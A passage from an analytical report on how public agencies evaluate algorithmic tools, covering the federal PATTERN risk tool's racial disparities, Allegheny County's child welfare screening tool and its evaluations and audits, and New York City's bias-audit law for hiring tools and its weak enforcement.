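| Black women, any offense | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic men, any offense | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Asian men, any offense | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |
| Native American men, any offense | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black men, violence | +5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +4.9 |

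All of these differences are statistically significant except the first one for Black men. They are averages, and the gap can be wider at the most important cutoff, between low and medium risk. At that cutoff in the 2014–15 data, about 54 percent of white women reoffended, compared with 44 percent of Black and Hispanic women.

The reviewers tried to reduce the disparities by finding the item that contributed most to them, adjusting its points, and repeating the process with the remaining items. This helped some groups but could increase the disparities for others, because everyone of the same sex gets the same points for the same answers. To match white men in the 2014–15 data, the general formula would have had to add about 15 points for Native American men and subtract about 13 for Asian men, and no one has found a set of shared weights that does both.

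Adding race to the formula could solve that problem, but it might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Missing records may also contribute to the problem. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest records to the national database, so some Native American prisoners may have longer criminal histories than PATTERN counts.

The Attorney General instead raised the cutoff between low and medium risk in the general formulas, from 33 points to 40 for men and from 35 to 39 for women. The change took effect on May 7, 2022, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*. It let more people earn the extra credits, including a larger share of minority prisoners. But it changed nobody's score, so it could not affect the disparities in the table, as the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation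 of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) acknowledges.

Among men below the new cutoff on the general formula, 27 percent of those released in 2019 reoffended, compared with 23 percent of those below the old cutoff in 2017. The department did not change the violence formulas' cutoffs, which alone kept 4.5 percent of men in the higher-risk group in the 2019 data, up from 1.3 percent in 2016 and 2017.

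Retraining on newer data might reduce the gap for Black men, which has grown since the 2009–13 prison releases used to set the weights. It is less likely to help Black women, whose risk PATTERN already overstated in those early data. The department has also looked into predicting convictions instead of arrests, and the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 to get the necessary data. By August 2024 the reviewers had measured the disparities in three successive reports, and PATTERN still used the weights from version 1.3.

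### The overdue review

The department has not kept to a yearly schedule for its reviews. After the first, in January 2021, the next three followed at intervals of 11, 15 and 17 months. In January 2026, the latest PATTERN review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, was from August 2024. A September 2024 entry concerns a separate system for assessing prisoners' needs. Unless the list was incomplete, the department published no PATTERN review in 2025.

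All the validations so far have used people who left prison before October 2019, months before staff began using PATTERN, so the researchers calculated their scores afterward from old records. The next review was due to be the most informative yet, because people released in the following year would be the first group to include prisoners whom staff had scored in custody.

Results could differ for them because completing programs now earns time off. Before the Act, finishing several courses may have been a sign that someone wanted to change. If many people now take them mainly to get out sooner, completion may predict less about behavior after release. The pandemic will also make the results harder to interpret, since it affected both early releases and arrests.

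## Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool

Local agencies can also have the capacity to evaluate a risk tool. The Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used one since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county hired outside evaluators before it began using the tool, and later gave critics enough data to challenge the tool's design.

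### From a phone call to a score

The county's child welfare hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires the county to investigate alleged child abuse. The other four fifths of reports concern risks such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, and call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps only with these discretionary reports.

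The tool uses the county's data warehouse, which links records of earlier child welfare cases, jail stays, juvenile probation, public benefits and behavioral health care. It estimates the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees one result for the household, based on the child with the highest score.

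Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) sets out the rules for using the scores. If the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

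Before 2016, screeners had to review such records themselves and couldn't do so efficiently. The department says they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But that comparison uses the tool's own scores to classify reports by risk, so it can't show that the tool's scores were more accurate than the screeners' decisions.

### What the county had

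Allegheny County had already linked its records when it invited bids for a predictive tool in 2014, with support from a local foundation. Many agencies have equally rich records but keep them in separate systems. According to the county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the winning university team, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The team built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports, more than three times the number of usable cases in California's first statewide pretrial study.

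The department also has staff who monitor the tool and publish research about it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) collects the tool's methodology, an ethics review, the department's response to that review, and two outside evaluations. The ethics reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, approved the tool largely because they considered it more accurate than earlier approaches. Dare worked at the University of Auckland, as did one of the tool's developers, so the review was less independent than it could have been.

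The county arranged the impact evaluation unusually early. It requested proposals in December 2015 and chose a Stanford University team in early 2016, months before screeners saw their first score. Broward County, by contrast, used COMPAS for 28 months before it had a local validation.

### The Stanford evaluation

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, examined whether decisions improved after screeners got the tool, which can't be determined by validating the scores alone. They compared 31,190 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with 33,966 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They adjusted for differences between the groups and checked whether outcomes changed abruptly when the county introduced the tool. A randomized trial would have given stronger evidence, but the county decided against one, mainly for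 practical reasons.

The evaluators counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. Investigators didn't know the score, which helped the evaluation because a high score couldn't sway them toward opening a case. The share of accurate decisions rose from 43 to 47 percent, which means more than half of the investigated children still met neither criterion.

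The gain was about 24 children a month, almost all of them white. Accuracy for Black children also rose at first, but the improvement faded. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate, and the evaluators detected no change in consistency between screeners. They concluded that the tool had "a modest positive effect on some screening outcomes".

Even that effect may not be due to the tool alone, because the county changed other rules at the same time. For example, it had required a home visit before dismissing a report about a household with a child under 7, and it lowered that age to 4. The evaluators also had to discard data from the tool's first four months, when it scored a report only if a child in the report already had a county record. This left out many newborns.

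The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) was more positive. It reported "no evidence of unintended adverse effects", but also a small but significant rise in repeat reports about children aged 4 to 6 whom the county had not investigated. The department attributed that rise to the new home-visit rule. It also credited the tool with reducing the racial gap in case openings, which narrowed largely because the county opened more cases for white children. The department published the full evaluation alongside its summary.

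*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) was a second evaluation, covering a later version of the tool. Because the pandemic made the results harder to interpret, it used abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect, as a comparison. After the county investigated a discretionary report, the risk that it would remove the child within 180 days was 33.4 percent lower than before the tool. The risk fell by 33.3 percent after abuse reports, so something other than the tool may explain most of the decline. There was stronger evidence that the tool reduced repeat reports, which fell after discretionary reports but not after abuse reports.

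### When the scores were wrong

In the tool's early period, faulty database queries returned zeros for some facts about families, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. The problem was in the inputs, unlike at the Dutch probation service, where formulas were swapped. The county disclosed the problem and shared its data with researchers, which gave them a rare chance to see what people do when an algorithm is wrong.

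De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. When a displayed score was too low, screeners often sent the report for investigation anyway. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. The outcomes supported their judgment. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent for investigation led to services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

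Screeners were less effective at protecting families from scores that were too high. When the software wrongly set investigation as the default, they still investigated 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for all reports with that default.

Screeners could work around the fault without noticing it because they had heard the call, could open the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

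This independence also limits the tool's benefits. By late 2018, screeners were following the default to investigate only 61 percent of the time, which the department saw as one reason decisions hadn't become more consistent. Following a tool more closely can increase both the benefit of its correct recommendations and the harm from its errors.

Not everyone who used the tool shared the county's analytic capacity. Screeners interviewed in 2022 didn't know which facts went into the score or how much each one counted. Some reran the tool with slightly altered data to work this out, a practice that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes as a collaborative "game". In 2024 the department planned a training module on the science behind the tool.

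Selective attention to risk scores may be common in child welfare. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

### Racial gaps with and without discretion

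Researchers have reached apparently conflicting conclusions about whether the tool widens or narrows racial gaps, partly because they compared different things.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The tool's recommendations without screeners' discretion (Carnegie Mellon) | the tool would flag two thirds of Black children and half of other children |
| Investigation rates before and after the tool, to December 2017 (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | slightly lower for Black children, slightly higher for white children |
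| Racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports, before and after (Rittenhouse and colleagues) | down from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points |
| Removals within 180 days of an investigated report, before and after (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince) | Black children: 8.7% to 5.0%; white children: 7.3% to 5.9% |

The Carnegie Mellon figures come from WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking*, which also reports that screeners disagreed with the tool at least a third of the time. Their overrides reduced the disparity the tool would have produced by itself. The other studies compare screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't. All the findings can be true if screeners using the tool produce smaller disparities than either screeners or the tool alone.

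The department relies heavily on the before-and-after studies. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports the removal gap as "100%" eliminated, but its table doesn't mark that reduction as statistically significant. It also calls the Rittenhouse study independent, although two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had developed the tool. The department's 2024 review of the research lists the Carnegie Mellon study in its references but doesn't discuss it.

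A smaller gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily fairer. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rates of neglect in each group. If those rates differ, equal investigation rates could mean that the county is missing more neglected children in one group or investigating too many families in the other.

### The ACLU's audit

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyzes data on rights abuses, asked the county for its data and received the records behind the model, with about 800 variables, as well as the weights for several versions and three months of live scores. The ACLU's resulting 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, argues that technical choices in the tool are policy decisions.

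The tool gives each household the score of its highest-scoring child. If someone reports neglect of a 5-year-old who scores 5, and the child's siblings score 10 and 18, the tool labels the whole family high-risk because of a sibling the caller may not have mentioned. Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households in the county's data would be labeled high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The county's reason for the rule is that its staff must assess every child in a report, but the developers mostly tested the tool's accuracy on individual children.

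The auditors also question variables that permanently mark a family, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been on juvenile probation. That was true of 27 percent of Black households and 9 percent of others. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing all the variables that permanently mark a family had the same effect.

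This weakens the case for keeping those variables, but AUC can fail to reflect changes that matter to individuals, as it did with PATTERN. Removing the variables would also leave most of the disparity. For reports involving at least five people, the racial gap in recommended investigations would shrink only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

The auditors asked the county for comment twice and had received none when they published. The department's 2024 review doesn't address the audit either. In it, the department responds to critics in general by saying that the tool has improved decisions and reduced racial gaps, and that many concerns come from misunderstanding. It says this about discussion groups in which parents, lawyers and social workers objected to wider surveillance and thought the money would be better spent on families. Some of those objections are about what the county should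 value, and evaluating the tool's accuracy can't resolve them.

Still, the county's openness made the argument much more precise. Critics of COMPAS could study its scores but couldn't retrain its secret formula to see what each variable contributed. Allegheny has also helped other researchers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists studies that used a set of about 80,000 of the county's hotline calls.

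### What should the tool predict?

The first version of the tool predicted both removals and further calls to the hotline. The developers later stopped predicting calls because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a more serious outcome and requires a judge's order. It is also easy to find in the county's records, whereas much neglect is never discovered.

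But the child welfare system decides which children to remove, and the tool learns from those past decisions. If the county and the courts removed children too readily from some kinds of families, a tool that predicted removals accurately would repeat that mistake, and its AUC could still be high. The tool can also influence its future data, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and removals usually happen after an investigation. Hiding the score from investigators reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

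*AI Mismatches* (2025) also notes that screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now, while the tool predicts removal from the home within two years. A child in a family with few county records could be in immediate danger and still have a low score.

Outcomes that the agency doesn't control could provide a better test. In a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, researchers looked at hospital visits for injuries and found that the racial gap shrank by 56 percent. Injuries are an imperfect measure too, since they miss much of the neglect described in discretionary reports. In 2024, almost eight years after launching its tool, Allegheny still listed evaluating the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

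Allegheny County's analytics site says the tool predicts foster care placement. In October 2026, the department's main page said the tool was still in use and described its prediction more broadly, as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Testing the predictions against removals can't establish that the tool predicts harm, because some harmed children stay at home and some removals may be mistakes.

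## New York City and independent audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but doesn't evaluate the tools itself. It therefore needs far less data than Allegheny County or a California probation office, but it does have to be able to recognize a bad audit.

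### Which tools the law covers

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

A tool counts if it uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The department defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

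Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool. The first weights the score at 40 percent and an interview and a work sample at 30 percent each. The second weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the other two. The law covers only the first employer, although both use the same software to score applicants.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners and read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it.

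The law puts the duties on employers because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The employer must hire the auditor, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation can bring at most $547,500 a year in fines.

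The law, much like California's SB 36, sets no minimum audit result, so an employer can publish an audit that shows severe disparities and keep using the tool.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, and the impact ratios are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations, such as Black women.

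Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this threshold. The ratio doesn't account for sample size. With 100 people in each group, the gap between 50 and 40 people selected is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The formula does not measure whether the selected people can do the job. Unlike a validation, a bias audit uses no data on later outcomes. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless to the employer, but given enough applicants, its impact ratios would be close to 1. A tool that picks the wrong people from every group can also have a high ratio. A low ratio may reflect real differences in applicants' experience. The ratio is another definition of fairness, different from both of those in the COMPAS dispute, because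 it compares only how often each group is selected.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even though few employers use the median as their cutoff. In the invented example below, an employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | – |
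| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The audit would report a perfect 1.00, although men would be three times as likely as women to get an interview.

The required calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age, disability or pregnancy. The law firm Seyfarth notes that an auditor may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The ratios also omit people whose race or sex is unknown, though the auditor must report how many there are. Suppose the example from Gerchick and colleagues had included 50 more applicants, all women whose sex was not recorded. If they were counted and none had advanced, the ratio for women would be 0.53. If all had advanced, women would have the highest selection rate, so their ratio would be 1 and the men's would fall to 0.83.

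Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked this data for far more people than they included. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

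### Employers that posted nothing

In the fall of 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

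These low numbers don't show that most employers broke the law. When no audit can be found, the employer may not use a hiring tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it is withholding or has posted somewhere hard to find. An employer with no notice on its website may have emailed the notice to candidates, which is legal. Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and an outsider can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but couldn't determine how many were required to.

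Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. The published audits in the study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the Cornell search began, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

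In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, but it shows that many employers did publish unflattering numbers.

Withholding results can still make financial sense, because a low published ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fine. Connecticut's new law, effective October 2027, draws on New York's but requires disclosure instead of bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools, though not necessarily to publish the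 results.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The employer chooses its auditor and normally pays for the audit. JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* describes the rules' limits on that choice. An auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also can't have an employment relationship with the employer during the audit, or a significant financial interest in the tool's use. An ordinary audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since otherwise employers couldn't hire auditors.

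In practice, audits were less independent than the requirement suggests. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed already had a relationship with the companies they were auditing. Some early audits were done inside the employer, on the theory that another department was independent enough. Several auditors also sold advice on data management or responsible AI, and two said advising paid better than auditing. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no clear equivalent.

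Some auditors defended closer ties with clients. One said that a client needed better data practices before a good audit was possible, and that helping to develop them required working together. This is a fair point, because some clients had never collected data on race or sex. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. The drawback of closer ties is that an auditor that has helped organize a client's data is then checking some of its own work.

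The auditor may also depend on the vendor, which often holds the data but has no duty under the law to share it. One auditor described getting vendors to cooperate as one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. Others found that nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked access to the data they needed.

Auditors have great freedom to choose which of the data they receive to use. One told the researchers that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would never do so. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

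None of this proves that payment by employers biases the results. The many published ratios below 0.8 show that paid auditors do report unfavorable results. But an employer that dislikes a result can withhold it or hire another auditor the next year, and the public would see only the audits the employer chose to post.

### What the published audits contain

The department doesn't collect the audits or keep a public list of them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the 116 audits, which came in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. Some employers overwrote the previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The law requires an audit every year while a tool is in use, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

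A careful reader could have caught some of the defects without seeing any applicant data:

- In 86 percent of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires it to disclose.
- In 54 percent, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The official formula doesn't allow this, because it divides by the highest rate. The usual cause was disagreement about which groups could serve as the comparison.
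- In some audits, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, as given in the same table.

Other weaknesses are legal, or at least hard to challenge. An auditor may use "test data" if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, and 16 percent of the reports did so. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which practically guarantees similar scores for every group in a large sample, regardless of how the tool behaves.

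Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that contained some identical results and probably drew on the same analyses. Pooling can be sensible for an employer with few applicants, for the same reason it helped small California counties. But it can hide how an employer's own cutoff affects its applicants, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

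Some companies made strong claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on any standard.

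### The Comptroller's review of the department

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The office has also audited the city government's own use of AI, according to City & State (2026).

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though that count does not show how many companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a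 fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the department checked employers that were already making some effort to comply. Its review couldn't have found an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing, which is probably the more serious kind of violation.

The department acknowledged that its technical expertise was limited, but it had arranged for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for assessing possible violations. According to DLA Piper, staff used neither when they assessed the 32 companies. Lack of expertise is therefore only part of the explanation, since the department could have asked the city's technical staff.

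Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and the department received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer they were reporting.

Better call routing would probably help only a little. A rejected applicant seldom knows whether software scored the application, let alone whether the employer gave the score more weight than the interview. Complaints work better for violations the victim can see, such as a missing refund.

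### The department's reply

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But most test complaints were misdirected, and the department didn't review employers without posted audits, so it was unlikely to find such evidence even if violations were common. The Comptroller's findings don't show that violations were widespread.

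It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could be especially useful because they might show how much weight a recruiter gives the score.

But the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff identified. It said only that it might review selected cases.

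Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. The department can at least read what employers post, as it did with the 32 companies. But this may not be enough to verify an audit, since the summary doesn't include the applicant records behind the ratios.

### Enforcement in 2026

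Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff since the Comptroller's audit, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, had by then been commissioner for ten months. The firm expects more complex, data-driven investigations, names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

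Levine has also emphasized enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Enforcement of Local Law 144 had been rare. The Comptroller's staff found that the department hadn't followed up to make sure employers fixed problems, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

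The new division could start quickly by reviewing the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found only 44 reports in 16 months, few enough for a small team to read them all and request the data behind the doubtful ones. Finding employers that should have posted an audit but didn't would require the proactive work that the department declined to do in 2025, before Levine took over.

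## How common these failures are and what causes them

Journalists, inspectors and researchers are more likely to write about an agency when something has gone wrong, so six cases can't show how often agencies fail to evaluate their algorithms. Surveys give a better idea, at least for risk tools in American criminal justice.

### Surveys of states and counties

The broadest survey is the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's 2017 *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*. The Clearinghouse, which had Justice Department funding, sent an online questionnaire to officials and researchers and got answers from 43 states. States had validated every tool they had developed or adapted themselves, but 58 percent of the tools they had bought had no local validation.

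Some of that gap is expected, because building a tool usually means fitting it to local records, and a state that can do this already has researchers and data. The gap therefore doesn't prove that buying a tool makes a state less careful.

The survey's validation questions also covered very few states, between 8 and 22 each, because they applied only where a state had a standard tool for all its jurisdictions.

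| Where the state uses the tool | States answering | Reported a validated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 12 | 83% |
| Programs in prison | 22 | 70% |
| Decisions to release prisoners | 10 | 50% |
| Parole supervision | 8 | 88% |
| Probation | 8 | 88% |

With eight states, one different answer changes the result by 12.5 percentage points. The scan doesn't give the count behind its 58 percent, but the table implies only about 16 unvalidated tools, so the percentage can't be based on many more than 27 purchased tools. Respondents also reported on their own states, and "validated" can mean very different things, as it does in California.

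The 83 percent figure for pretrial tools represents 10 of 12 states. In 54 percent of states, local jurisdictions choose their own pretrial tools, and the survey didn't cover whether anyone had validated those.

Local agencies seem to do worse. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) covered 89 counties and two cities, two in three of which used a pretrial tool. According to Mapping Pretrial Injustice, the scan found that only 45 percent of jurisdictions had validation studies. About two thirds of tool users had a study if that figure is a share of all 91 places, but fewer than half did if it is a share of tool users alone. Some had not had much time, since nearly half of jurisdictions had introduced a tool within the previous five years, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023).

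Many of these agencies also lacked the records needed for a validation. Most places in the 2019 scan had no figures on how many people they released, how many came to court or how many faced new charges. The Bureau of Justice Statistics commissioned a trial survey to find out whether it could collect national pretrial data, and local jurisdictions had trouble reporting even totals.

*Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina* (2024), from the UNC School of Government Criminal Justice Innovation Lab, sent questionnaires to 26 counties, got 19 replies and interviewed staff in ten counties. Eleven counties named the tool they used, and at most four of them had validated it on local data. One county had built its own tool but, unlike the states in the national scan, had not validated it.

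Even fewer agencies check whether a tool achieves its purpose. Mapping Pretrial Injustice interviewed officials at 38 pretrial agencies and got email answers from 18 more. About two thirds of the jurisdictions didn't track the tool's effect on their jail population, according to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*. The groups that run the project oppose these tools, but this finding comes from the agencies' own answers.

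### Records requests and government audits

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states about six prediction programs. In almost every case, they didn't receive enough to judge how the algorithm worked or whether it was fair. Trade secrecy was an obstacle, but a bigger one was that governments had few records of how the tools were built or tested. Contractors may have tested the tools without giving agencies the results, but then the agencies couldn't act on them.

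In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of AI at four state agencies, responsible for prisons, motor vehicles, transportation and older people. The audit covered almost six years, to November 2024. None of the four agencies had periodically checked that its AI was accurate and unbiased, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The state's eight-page AI policy had two sentences on managing bias.

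The Comptroller gave examples in a newspaper article, DiNapoli (2025), in *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems*. One agency had never tested the accuracy of the software it used to confirm people's identities by voice. Another said it didn't use AI because it didn't consider facial recognition to be AI. Identity software is much easier to test than a risk tool, because an agency could ask people it already knows to try the system and count the errors the same day.

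The auditors examined procedures, so they didn't show that any of these systems was inaccurate. Four agencies out of roughly 100 are also not a representative sample. A fuller count has been hard to get. New York now requires agencies to disclose AI that directly affects the public, but only 13 had publicly reported any by July 2026 (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*). As with employers that posted no hiring audit, outsiders can't tell how many of the other agencies have nothing to report.

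The Comptroller audited New York City's own use of AI in 2023 and published a follow-up on August 27, 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had partially implemented all three earlier recommendations, but its technology office still had no procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. Risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city has budgeted six positions for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to evaluate the tools. The office was due to open by June 2026, but by late August the city had announced nothing further about its work.

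### The six cases side by side

The surveys show that missing evaluations are common, but they say little about the causes. The six cases have more detail on those.

| | California counties | COMPAS buyers | Dutch probation | PATTERN | Allegheny County | New York City hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who evaluated** | Judicial Council; consultants in Yolo | a university in Broward; state researchers in New York; nobody in Wisconsin by 2016 | the developer, then an inspectorate | two outside researchers, who later helped rebuild the tool | a Stanford team; later the ACLU | auditors chosen by employers |
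| **Who paid** | the state; Yolo for its own study | New York for its study; unclear for Broward | the government for the inspection; unclear for the validation | Justice Department | the county, for the Stanford study | normally the employer |
| **Data available** | 4 to 13,247 usable cases per county | 5,575 cases in Broward; 16,303 in New York | 15,401 people | 155,061 people in the 2021 test | about 65,000 children | race or sex missing for some applicants in 83% of audits |
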